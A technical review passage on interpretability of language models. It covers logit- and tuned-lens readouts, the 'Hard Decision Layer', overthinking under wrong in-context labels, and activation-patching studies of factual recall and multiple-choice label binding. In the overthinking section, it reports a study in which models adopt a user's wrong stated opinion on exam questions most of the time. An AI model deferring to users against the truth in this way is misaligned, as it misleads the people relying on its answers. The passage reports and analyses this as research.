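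Yan and Jia measured contributions to scores, not ranks in the full hidden state, so their results do not show how often such reversals happen. They used one prompt template per model and dataset, and analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct. Questions with a single answer give the model no earlier answer to suppress, and Gupta and colleagues found similar patterns for first and last crossings on these questions. Still, the first token of a longer answer reached rank 1 in Llama-3-8B at around layer 25, before the layers where the model's chat version starts to suppress answers. For lists, a first crossing at that depth would poorly predict what the model finally writes.

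## Readouts on multiple-choice and other fixed answers

When a question comes with a fixed list of answers, the prompt contains every permitted label. A readout can then separately show the layer where these labels become the highest-ranked tokens in the vocabulary and the layer where one label becomes more likely than the others.

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to the same four models on four such tasks. In MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the model answers A, B, C or D. In SST, it labels sentences from film reviews "positive" or "negative". In the other two tasks, it judges whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same thing. Every prompt began with four solved examples.

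### Collecting the labels, then choosing

The mean ranks of the permitted labels improved steeply in the early layers, and the labels usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the model. Gupta and colleagues call this step option collection. In the remaining layers, the labels competed. For Pythia-6.9B on MMLU, the leading letter kept changing, with some preference for "A" in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last of the model's 32 layers. The other models had similar preferences, and those of GPT-2 XL were extreme.

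Each of the four solved examples ends in a permitted label, so a model could bring "A" or "positive" near the top of the readout by copying from those positions, without understanding the question.

The evidence for a long period of choosing is weaker, because the published curves average the rank of each label over all questions. Suppose a model settles 100 questions at layer 18 of 32, choosing each letter 25 times, and the other three letters fill ranks 2 to 4 at random. The mean rank of "A" is then

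0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5

and the same holds for B, C and D. All four curves would lie at 2.5 from layer 18 to the end, exactly as they would if the model were still picking letters at random. A few questions would be enough to change which curve leads.

The model could also be settling early even though "positive" leads. If the final answers are half "positive" and half "negative", and the readout at layer 28 ranks "positive" first for 60 percent of reviews, then up to 90 percent of reviews may already have their final label. To show when the model settles, the curves would have to track each review's final label, as they do for words and facts.

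### The transition layer

Gupta and colleagues mark the boundary between the two steps with the transition layer, the earliest layer at which the permitted labels fill the top ranks. The top four tokens must be A, B, C and D for MMLU, and the top two must be "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment task. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B, this layer agreed well with the results of swapping hidden states between tasks, a test that doesn't use the lens.

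In Llama-3-8B, the permitted answers filled the top ranks too late. On the sentiment task, one of the top two ranks often went to "neutral", which was not a permitted answer. In one example, "positive" ranked first from about layer 20 of 32, but the second rank went to "neutral" or to the same word without its leading space until at least layer 29. On MMLU, the top four often included only three of the answer letters, sometimes with a lower-case letter as well.

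The definition is fragile because it depends on whichever label appears last and counts only one spelling of each. Adding up the probabilities of all spellings, and finding the layer at which the permitted answers together hold most of the probability, would avoid part of the problem. "Neutral" would still count as an error, but it suggests that the middle layers had recognised a sentiment task before they had narrowed the answers to the two in the prompt.

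### The Hard Decision Layer

In *The Hard Decision Layer* (July 2026), Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that a model selects its answer mostly at one layer. They tested four instruction-tuned models on 100 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (combining facts), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). They reduced every question to four options and ended the prompt with an opening bracket, so that the next token should be a letter.

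They applied the logit lens at the last position and ranked the four letters against each other, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Let r(l) be the average rank, after layer l, of the letter that the model finally chooses. The Hard Decision Layer is the layer l with the largest value of

r(l−1) − r(l)

which is the steepest improvement from one layer to the next. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order and would select the largest setback. The paper's description and results fit the version given here.)

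These are the results for QASC:

| Model | Hard Decision Layer | Average rank of final choice, before and at this layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18 of 32 | 2.35, 1.42 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20 of 32 | 1.86, 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 25 of 36 | 2.31, 1.04 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
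| Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct | 32 of 40 | 2.41, 1.56 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Random guessing would give an average rank of 2.5 and an accuracy of 0.25. Before the Hard Decision Layer, most models were close to both values, although Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was already 0.45. Qwen's accuracy on CommonsenseQA jumped the most, from 0.26 to 0.87.

For Qwen and Mistral, the layer was the same on all four datasets. On SuperGPQA, it moved from 18 to 23 for Llama and from 32 to 33 for Granite.

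### How final the decision is

Any curve that improves has a steepest step, so some layer would meet this definition even in a model that settled gradually. Whether the step amounts to a decision depends on how much changes in later layers.

At layer 25, Qwen's final choice already ranked first on nearly all questions. Its average rank was between 1.01 and 1.09 on the four datasets. Each question where another letter ranked first adds at least 1 to the sum of the ranks, so this can have happened on at most 9 of 100 questions in any dataset.

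Llama's choice is much less settled at its Hard Decision Layer. On the three datasets where this was layer 18, accuracy rose by a further 0.14 to 0.17 by the end. The share of questions on which the readout at this layer favoured a letter that Llama did not finally choose can be estimated from the published ranks. Since a rank among four letters can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, the mean and standard deviation together limit this share. On QASC, the standard deviation of 0.62 implies a share of about 35 to 37 percent. On MMLU-Pro, the mean of 1.97 and standard deviation of 1.05 imply a share between about 47 and 61 percent.

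The model may have even more left to decide after the step. The paper describes its accuracy figures in one place as averages over all layers before and after the step, and in another as values for single layers. If Llama's 0.59 on QASC is an average over layers 18 to 32, accuracy at layer 18 was probably lower.

On SuperGPQA, Llama's accuracy instead fell from 0.41 to 0.32 after layer 23. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, so some of this fall could be due to chance. Llama's final accuracy was not far above guessing. If the scores of the four letters are close, small contributions from later layers can reorder them, which might also explain why the steepest step moved.

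Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that one could remove the layers after the decision, up to 43.75 percent of Llama's, and keep competitive accuracy. Their results support this for Qwen but not for Llama.

### Fine-tuning and label style

To test whether the layer depends on training, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 questions for each dataset, training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The Hard Decision Layer stayed the same in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved from layer 23 to layer 18. They conclude that the layer is invariant to fine-tuning, but one pass of light training on a familiar format is a mild test of that claim.

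In this experiment, fine-tuning raised Llama's final accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 0.80 to 0.86, but its intermediate accuracy, measured after the Hard Decision Layer, fell from 0.63 to 0.60. On MMLU-Pro, final accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.65 and intermediate accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The improvement therefore appeared late in the model, which suggests that the layers after 18 do more than pass on a finished choice. In Qwen, by contrast, fine-tuning improved intermediate and final accuracy on MMLU-Pro about equally.

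Changing the number of options on QASC to three or five did not move the layer in either model. Neither did replacing the letters with Arabic or Roman numerals, but the style of the labels affected how complete the step was. These are Qwen's accuracies on QASC:

| Labels | Before layer 25 | After layer 25 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
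| i, ii, iii, iv | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

With Roman numerals, Qwen ended up at least as accurate, but much more of the improvement came in the late layers. The paper suggests that multiple-choice questions in the training data use letters and Arabic numerals more often. The model may first select an answer by its content and then find the matching label, which would take more layers when the labels are unfamiliar. Ranking only the labels cannot separate these two steps.

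### Larger models and earlier decisions

In these four models, the relative depth of the Hard Decision Layer falls as size increases, from 80 percent in the 2-billion-parameter Granite to 56 percent in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal take this as a sign that models with more capacity select answers earlier.

Four models are too few to support a relationship between model size and depth. If size had no effect, depth would still consistently rise or consistently fall with size one time in twelve. The models also come from four developers and differ in training data and number of layers.

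A comparison within one model family suggests instead that larger models decide later. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 278 pairs of short texts. The texts in each pair differ only in a word or phrase, such as a negation, that reverses the right answer. Deng recorded the last depth at which the readout's preference between two answers disagreed with the model's output. This depth increased with model size, reaching 55 to 59 percent in the largest models. The result does not directly refute the other study, because it measures the last crossing rather than the steepest step and the task has two answers instead of four. But it removes much of the reason to expect larger models to decide earlier.

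### Why the two accounts differ

Gupta and colleagues describe a choice that continues into the late layers, whereas Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe one made mostly at a single layer. Some of this disagreement comes from how they group the data, because averages for each label can hide early settling that a curve for the finally chosen letter would show.

Ranking only the letters also hides option collection. For example, at layer 10 of a 32-layer model, the four letters might rank 900th, 1,200th, 3,000th and 7,000th in the vocabulary. A study that compares them only with each other would record these ranks as 1, 2, 3 and 4, as though the model were already choosing among them. The near-random order before the Hard Decision Layer may therefore come from layers where the letters are not yet likely outputs.

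The logit lens could be part of why the step looks abrupt. If earlier layers encode the choice differently, it would seem to appear all at once when the encoding changes. Deng found that the logit lens can be especially misleading for Llama. In Llama-3-8B, the lens showed a middle-layer preference of 0.72 for the wrong answer, but the preference was only 0.023 when Deng moved the hidden states into a neutral text and let the model continue. Repeating the Hard Decision Layer experiments with a tuned lens would show whether the step remains. But the final token usually appears earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, so the choice of lens alone is unlikely to explain why Gupta and colleagues see a longer contest.

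The type of model is a more plausible reason. Gupta and colleagues used base models without instruction tuning, two of which, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, are old and probably weak on exam questions. A model that cannot answer a question has little basis for ranking the answer letters, so their order may keep changing up to the last layer. Instruction-tuned models have been trained to answer questions in a requested format. The prompts also differed, with four solved examples in one study and none in the other's template.

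Running base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model on the same questions, with both lenses and over the whole vocabulary, would separate these causes. On present evidence, both accounts may hold for Llama. The model would then collect the labels in the first half of the layers, take a large step just past the middle and make many corrections after that.

### Preferences for one label

"A" may take an early lead because the token is common in text, or because the model favours whichever option stands in a certain position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these two explanations. The paper tested models with the correct answer placed at A, B, C and D in turn and found that some of them avoided "D". It notes that this design cannot separate the two explanations, because each letter always labels the same position. Listing the options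 in the order D, C, B, A would separate them.

If the token "A" itself causes its lead in middle layers, that lead may be another case of the preference for common tokens that appears in ordinary text. *Anchored Answers* (2024) looked for the source of the bias toward "A" in the feed-forward networks of GPT-2 models. It used only questions whose correct answer was another letter, so that a correct "A" could not be counted as bias.

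Deng's measure removes a constant preference by subtraction. For each text in a pair, the margin m is the readout's score for one answer minus its score for the other. The measure at layer l is

D(l) = m_a(l) − m_b(l)

where a and b are the two texts. If the readout adds 3 points to "yes" whatever the text, both margins rise by 3 and D stays the same. The sign of D at an intermediate layer then shows whether the layer distinguishes the two texts in the same direction as the output.

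Deng also found that, on 96 pairs of short scenarios, the middle-layer preference for the wrong answer was about five times larger in the scores of the full answer phrases than in the scores of their labels. A flat readout for "A" and "B" therefore doesn't rule out a preference at that layer between the answers they stand for.

### Overthinking

Later layers can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied this with prompts whose solved examples had wrong labels. In the sentiment task, for instance, the prompt labelled every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive". They used eleven models and fourteen classification datasets, and corrected for label preferences by comparing each label's probability with its median over the dataset.

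In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or wrong. It then rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones, a drop that Halawi and colleagues call overthinking. They call the layers where the two accuracies diverge critical layers. In the 28-layer GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. In the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, it came between layers 13 and 17. With wrong examples, Llama-2-7B's readout at layer 19 was more accurate than its final output on all fourteen datasets.

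The size of the effect varied considerably. These are average accuracies in percent with wrong examples:

| Model | All layers | Late layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 (after layer 16 of 28) |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 (after layer 30 of 48) |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 (after layer 32 of 44) |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only the gain for GPT-J is clearly large. With correct examples, removing GPT-J's late layers lowered its score by just 1.5 points.

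Most of the damage in GPT-J came from attention. Accuracy was 47.6 percent after removing only the late attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, and 38.0 percent after removing only the late feed-forward networks. Halawi and colleagues then identified five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and raise those labels' scores. Removing these five heads shrank the gap between correct and wrong examples by 38.9 percent on average.

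It is debatable whether the final answers are mistakes. Forty examples that consistently swap two labels could be an instruction to swap them, and a model that follows it is wrong only by the usual meaning of the words. To test whether the model learns a new labelling, the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", which have no usual meaning in this task. Accuracy still fell in the later layers, but the intermediate readouts no longer beat guessing. The earlier correct readouts therefore depended on what the label words mean. This doesn't settle whether the model should follow the swapped labels.

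In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) reproduced the drop on eight classification tasks with newer models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and versions of both trained to give better intermediate predictions. They nevertheless ruled out answers from the first half of the layers, which were often confident but wrong.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a single wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to MMLU questions. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7 percent of the time on average. The researchers then used the logit lens to trace the preference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The readouts with and without the opinion looked alike in the first ten of 32 layers and separated at around layers 16 to 19. The correct letter gained ground there when the prompt contained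 no opinion. When the opinion was present, the user's letter gained ground instead, and the correct letter never built up a strong lead that later layers could reverse.

Using letters as answers may explain why the correct answer did not rise and fall as it did in Halawi and colleagues' experiments. A word like "positive" is related to the content of a review, so a readout can favour it before the model has worked out the format, whereas the letter "B" means nothing until the model has connected it to an option. The separation found by Wang and colleagues is close to layer 18, the Hard Decision Layer of the same Llama model. Both studies use the logit lens, so they could share its errors, but replacing hidden states near these layers also reduced agreement with the user.

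Models can suppress a correct answer even when the prompt contains no misleading examples. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the logit lens to trace where this happens when models count the characters in a word. Sok and colleagues likewise found that, on factual questions, an answer can be readable at intermediate layers without being the one the model selects.

In Deng's paired texts, by contrast, the middle-layer readouts temporarily favoured the wrong answer and the late layers corrected them, so at least 97 percent of final answers were right. Stopping at a middle layer would have made GPT-J more accurate on prompts with wrong examples, but it would have produced the wrong answer on pairs where the readout at that layer favoured it.

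## Replacing hidden states: the layer at which an answer controls the output

Unlike probes and readouts, activation patching tests whether a hidden state controls what the model writes.

### What a patch can show

Take two prompts that a model answers correctly but differently: "The capital of France is" (Paris) and "The capital of Japan is" (Tokyo). Patching the last position takes four steps:

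1. Run the Japan prompt, called the donor, and save the hidden state at "is" after every layer.
2. Run the France prompt, called the receiver, and after layer l replace the hidden state at "is" with the one saved after the same layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run and record the output.
4. Repeat for every layer.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, use the same steps for multiple-choice questions. Some studies count how often the output switches to the donor's answer. Others use a graded measure based on s, the score of the donor's answer:

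effect = (s_patched − s_receiver) / (s_donor − s_receiver)

If "Tokyo" scores 4 in the France run, 14 in the Japan run and 9 after the patch, the effect is 0.5.

The two ends of the resulting curve are fixed in advance. Before the first layer, both prompts have the same vector at the last position because both end in "is", so swapping it changes nothing. After the last layer, the model computes its output from the replaced state alone, so the output matches the donor's. Every model must switch between these two points, and an experiment can only measure where it switches and how abruptly.

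A patch can succeed at layer 20 of 32 when the state holds only "Japan" and later layers look up the capital, as in the Statue of Liberty example. A patch at layer 10 can fail even though the state holds "Japan", if later layers overwrite "Japan" with information from the position of "France".

The state saved at layer 20 contains everything that layers 1 to 20 added, so an earlier layer may have produced the answer even if patching at layer 20 succeeds. To find the layer responsible, researchers patch only what a single attention or feed-forward component adds.

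### Three steps in recalling a fact

Before patching the last position became common for facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the positions where hidden states affect the answer. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which made the right answer, "Seattle", less likely. They then restored one hidden state at a time to its value from the run without noise.

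Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state after layer 15 at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at this position brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring states at the last position of the prompt also had a strong effect, but only in late layers, where attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

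Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the information travels. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is "is owned by" and the answer is "Apple". Their main method, attention knockout, prevents the last position from reading chosen earlier positions across several consecutive layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). They found that the information travels in three steps.

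The first is subject enrichment, in which the early layers add many facts about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to these states and measured the share of the 50 highest-ranked tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose with depth to nearly 50 percent. For "Iron Man", the tokens at layer 40 of 48 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Removing the contributions of ten early feed-forward networks at this position reduced the share by about 88 percent, while removing those of attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

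In the second step, the relation reaches the last position. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent, and its effect peaked at earlier layers than the effect of blocking attention to the subject. This was true whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

In the third step, attribute extraction, attention at the last position uses the relation to select one of the many facts stored at the subject. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. In 68.2 percent of the prompts given to GPT-2 XL, at least one layer's attention contribution ranked the final answer first when passed through the unembedding. The feed-forward contributions did so in 31.3 percent.

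When attention extracted the answer from the subject's position, the answer's average rank there was about 1,000, so extraction does more than copy the top token. "Apple" would be present at "Music" long before a readout there could show it as the answer.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that knockout doesn't rule out some information reaching the last position before the blocked window. They also worked with two older models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more to recall at the last subject token than the feed-forward networks do. The general route from subject to last position may hold across more models than the specific roles of attention and feed-forward networks.

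Where a fact is stored is also a poor guide to where it can be edited. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, who edited facts by changing weights outside the locations that tracing had identified.

### The relation takes control before the entity

Knockout shows when the last position needs to read the relation and the subject, but not when its own state can impose either on the output. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the latter by patching the last position in four models. The prompts fall into eight families, whose answers are a country's capital or language, a verb's past tense or present participle, a noun's plural, an adjective's opposite or comparative, or an element's chemical symbol. Agarwal uses "entity" for the word the relation is applied to, such as "France", "walk" or "gold".

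With "The capital of France is" as the receiver, different donors give different outputs depending on what the patch carries over:

| Donor prompt | Relation only | Entity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official language of France is | French | Paris | French |
| The capital of Japan is | Paris | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| The official language of Japan is | French | Tokyo | Japanese |

The first donor tests whether the relation transfers, and the second tests whether the entity does. Agarwal patched every second layer and defined the onset as the first tested layer where the patch succeeded in more than 40 percent of cases, if it also passed that threshold at the next tested layer.

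With the third donor, the two signals would lead to different outputs. "French" is the most informative output because it is neither the receiver's answer nor the donor's. The model can produce it only by applying the donor's relation to the receiver's country.

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | "French"-type outputs peak | "Japanese"-type outputs overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
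| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 26 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 20 | 24 |

In Llama-3-8B, patching the state at "is" after layer 14 typically changes the output from "Paris" to "French". By that layer, the state already determines that the answer will be a language, but later layers still take the country from the receiver's text. The same patch after layer 24 usually produces "Japanese".

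In a control with mismatched entities, 79 to 86 percent of patches at the best layer gave the "French" type of answer, and at most 11 percent gave the donor's own answer. Middle-layer patches therefore do not simply copy a finished answer. The control and the competition peak at the same layer in every model, but this is not independent confirmation because both use the same kind of prompt pair.

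Agarwal describes "Japanese" as a win for the entity, but this output requires both the relation and the entity from the donor, since the entity alone would give "Tokyo". So in the late layers, the donor's complete answer takes over. This must happen eventually, because a patch after the last layer copies the donor's output. In line with this, patches from unrelated prompts also overwrote the answer in late layers in more than 90 percent of cases, but almost never produced the "French" type of output at any layer.

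The gap between the relation onset and the entity onset depends on the threshold. For Llama-3-8B, raising the threshold from 20 to 50 percent moves the relation onset from layer 4 to layer 14 but the entity onset only from layer 18 to layer 20, so the gap shrinks from 14 layers to 6. Control by the relation thus builds up gradually, while control by the entity arrives within a few layers. The relation onset came first in all four models at all four thresholds tested.

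### Patching the country instead of the last word

To find which position holds the information about the entity before it controls the output, Agarwal compared two patches on 83 pairs with the same relation and different entities. One replaced the state at the last position, as before. The other replaced the state at the entity's position. For example, the donor's state at "Japan" replaced the receiver's state at "France".

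In early and middle layers, patching the entity position switched the answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases, while patching the last position switched it in only two of the 83 pairs (2.4 percent). In late layers, patching the last position switched the answer in 88 to 97 percent of cases, and patching the entity position did so in only 2 to 4 percent. In Llama-3-8B, the two success rates crossed between layers 20 and 22.

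The experiment's design guarantees success at the earliest layers. Replacing the embedding of "France" with that of "Japan" amounts to typing a different country into the prompt, and a model that has learned both capitals will then answer "Tokyo". The early success therefore doesn't show that the model has computed anything about Japan at that point, although Agarwal takes it as evidence that the model has the entity's information from the start and only routes it late.

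The layer at which the entity patch stops working is more informative. By layer 22 of 32, replacing the hidden state at "France" no longer changes the answer, because the last position has already read the information needed to produce it. This transfer agrees with the extraction step that Geva and colleagues found in other models using a different method.

A further test added vectors to the hidden state instead of replacing it. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, a relation vector redirected the answer in 77 percent of cases and an entity vector in 16 percent. In late layers, the relation vector succeeded in 59 percent of cases and the entity vector in 95 percent. The comparison is somewhat uneven because each relation vector was an average over many prompts, while each entity vector was specific to a pair.

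These results come from 171 short fill-in-the-blank prompts and models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every template, the relation comes before the entity ("the capital of France"), so the state at "France" could already contain its capital. The experiments score only the first token of each answer, so they show the layer at which "New" would start to control the output, but not whether "York" and "City" are settled by that layer.

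### From a film review to an exam question

Gupta and colleagues studied answers from a fixed list by patching hidden states from one task into another. The donor prompt was a request for the sentiment of a film review, and the receiver was an MMLU question. At each layer, they took the hidden state from which the model predicts the sentiment label and put it at the corresponding position in the MMLU question. They then counted how often the output was a letter, a sentiment label or something else.

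Pythia-6.9B, the main example, still answered the exam question with a letter when an early layer was patched. When the patched layer was past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The other models switched in much the same way.

The only options in the exam prompt are letters, so the remaining layers cannot have copied "positive" from them. The transplanted state must have carried at least the identity of the task or its labels. This evidence, obtained without a lens, supports the idea that the model fixes the set of possible answers at an identifiable depth.

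However, the experiment can't show at which layer the model chooses an answer within that set. It counts every letter alike, so an early patch that changed the model's answer from B to C would appear to have no effect. Likewise, it counts the output of a late patch as a sentiment answer whether or not the label matches the review. Suppose the patch after layer 18 produces "positive" for every review, and only patches after layer 26 produce the label the model gave that particular review. The published measure would show a switch at layer 18, although the model did not choose between the labels until layer 26. This resembles the relation and the entity in factual recall, where the state first determines what kind of answer to give and later which one.

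Gupta and colleagues argue that the switch supports their two phases, in which the model collects the options and then reasons about them. The patch supports the collecting phase well, but testing the reasoning phase requires a donor and a receiver that have the same labels and differ in which one is correct.

### Which option, then which letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues reordered the options of a question so that the correct one was at A in one version and at B in another, then patched the last position between the two. They analysed an instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B (32 layers), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers). The questions came from MMLU, from HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and from an artificial task that states a colour and immediately asks for it ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?").

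In Olmo, layer 24 was decisive on both tasks. On the colour task, patches switched the predicted letter to the donor's only from layer 24 on. On HellaSwag, layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect. Since the colour task requires almost no knowledge and HellaSwag requires common sense, the decisive layer seems to depend more on the format of the question than on its difficulty. However, the patches cover only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, so they may leave out the hardest cases.

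Patching single components traced the effect to attention, and at layer 24 to one of that layer's 32 heads. In the later layers, one to four heads per layer noticeably raised the scores of the answer letters. The feed-forward networks raised the scores of all four letters together and did little to change the differences between them.

But the effect at layer 24 might come from the letter "B" or from the position of the correct option, since "B" always labels the second option in the usual format. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore also changed the labels and left the correct option in place. When they patched from a prompt with A, B, C and D into the same question with 1, 2, 3 and 4, the decisive layer was 29 instead of 24. One explanation they offer is that layer 24 encodes the position of the correct option, and layer 29 encodes the label at that position.

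A combined patch would test this explanation more directly. The donor's answer would be "B", its second option, and the receiver's would be "1", its first. If the state after layer 26 carries only the position, patching it should produce "2", which neither prompt would produce by itself. Patching from layer 29 on should produce "B". An output of "2" would be the same kind of evidence as "French" in the experiment with countries.

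### Heads that fetch the label

Chinchilla 70B, an 80-layer Google DeepMind model, provides a plausible mechanism for these two stages. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers questions from six MMLU topics on which it does well. They calculated how much each attention head and feed-forward network adds directly to the score of the correct letter, relative to the other letters. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward networks) accounted for 80 percent of the positive contributions. Patching all 45 together from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's accuracy on that answer.

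Some of these are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the label of the correct option and copy it into the output. The one with the largest direct effect is in layer 40. To find the right label, these heads depend on earlier heads, such as one in layer 24 that moves information about the text of the correct option to the last position. Lieberum and colleagues call these earlier heads content gatherers.

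An attention head finds its target by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. For the correct letter heads, three dimensions of these vectors were enough to tell the labels apart without loss of performance. The researchers tested whether these dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list" by giving the model other labels. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads still recovered between a third and half of the loss. With numbers, they contributed nothing, and Chinchilla itself did poorly. So the heads use position in the list to some extent, but also something specific to A, B, C and D.

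A model can have some knowledge of the answer but be unable to produce the right label. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 26 percent on MMLU, about the level of guessing, when it had to give the answer's letter. It scored 32 percent when it was scored instead by comparing the probabilities it gave to the texts of the options.

Patching single heads can give a misleading estimate of their importance. The two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when Lieberum and colleagues patched them and let the rest of the model respond. Later components may compensate for the change, or mixing activations from two prompts may produce behavior that neither prompt produces alone. A layer that seems unimportant under patching may therefore still affect the output in an ordinary run.

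Unusual labels also delay control in smaller models. When the options in Wiegreffe and colleagues' prompts were labelled with letters such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's readouts in the later layers first favoured A, B, C and D, then switched abruptly to the correct label at layer 29 of 32. Qwen2.5-1.5B made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. Patching confirmed the delay in Olmo, where replacing the hidden state at the last position could make the model output an unusual label only from layer 29 on.

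This fits the finding from *The Hard Decision Layer* that Roman numerals shift more of Qwen3-4B's improvement into its last layers.

### Choosing before the prompt asks for an answer

These experiments on letters mainly patch the last position, so they could miss a choice the model made at an earlier position. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked at the line breaks after the options, before "Answer: (" in the prompt. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) on school science questions and a colour task.

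A linear probe could identify the winning option from the middle-layer hidden state at the last of these line breaks. At the opening bracket, where the model has to produce the letter, a probe could do this only in later layers. The researchers then shuffled the labels without moving the options or retraining the probes. The probes at the line break still identified the winning option's position but not its new letter, while the late-layer probes at the bracket identified the letter but no longer the position.

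Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option and then bind it to a letter. To test whether the part of the hidden state that the probe uses controls the output, they patched only that part. The patch had a negligible effect at the line break and at the word "Answer", but a large effect at the bracket. They infer that the early signal does not determine the letter by itself.

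Another of their experiments suggests that the line breaks have more control than this. They trained a second probe to tell from the line break after each option whether that option is correct, and patched the single direction this probe uses. Suppose that in one prompt "white" is correct and has the label A, while "grey" has the label B. In the other prompt the labels are swapped, so the right answer is B. The researchers matched the line breaks in two ways:

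| Where the saved value for "white" goes | What changes if the direction means "correct" | Effect in Llama | Effect in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| To "white", now labelled B | Nothing, since "white" is correct in both prompts | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| To the option labelled A, now "grey" | "Grey" is marked as correct, so the answer becomes A | 0.87 | 0.45 |

Wong and colleagues interpret the stronger effect in the second row as a sign that the direction is tied to the label. A simpler explanation, based on the middle column, is that the direction marks an option as correct and later layers look up its label. If so, a signal at the line breaks helps control the answer, strongly in Llama and more weakly in Qwen. The negligible effect of the first probe's directions then shows only that the model doesn't read the winner from those directions at that position.

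A 2025 benchmark study by Mueller and colleagues points to a similar process. As Wong and colleagues summarise it, models compute an index for the correct option and then look up the symbol at that index. In the middle layers, the information about order moves from the position of the correct symbol to the last position.

### Controlling layers and readable layers

For a few models, there are both patching results and readouts for comparable content:

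| Model | What is settled | Controls the output from | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | First token of a short factual answer | Layer 20 | Layer 20 for one-token answers, 25 for the first token of longer ones |
| Olmo 7B, instruction-tuned (32 layers) | Which option is correct | Layer 24 | Largest rises in the letter's score at layers 26 and 29 |
| Olmo 7B, labels such as Q, Z, R, X | Which label to write | Layer 29 | Layer 29 |
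| GPT-2 XL (48 layers), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B (32 layers each) | Letter or sentiment label | About the transition layer | The transition layer |
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | Letter or sentiment label | Before the transition layer | The transition layer |

The transition layer is the one at which the permitted answers fill the top ranks under the tuned lens.

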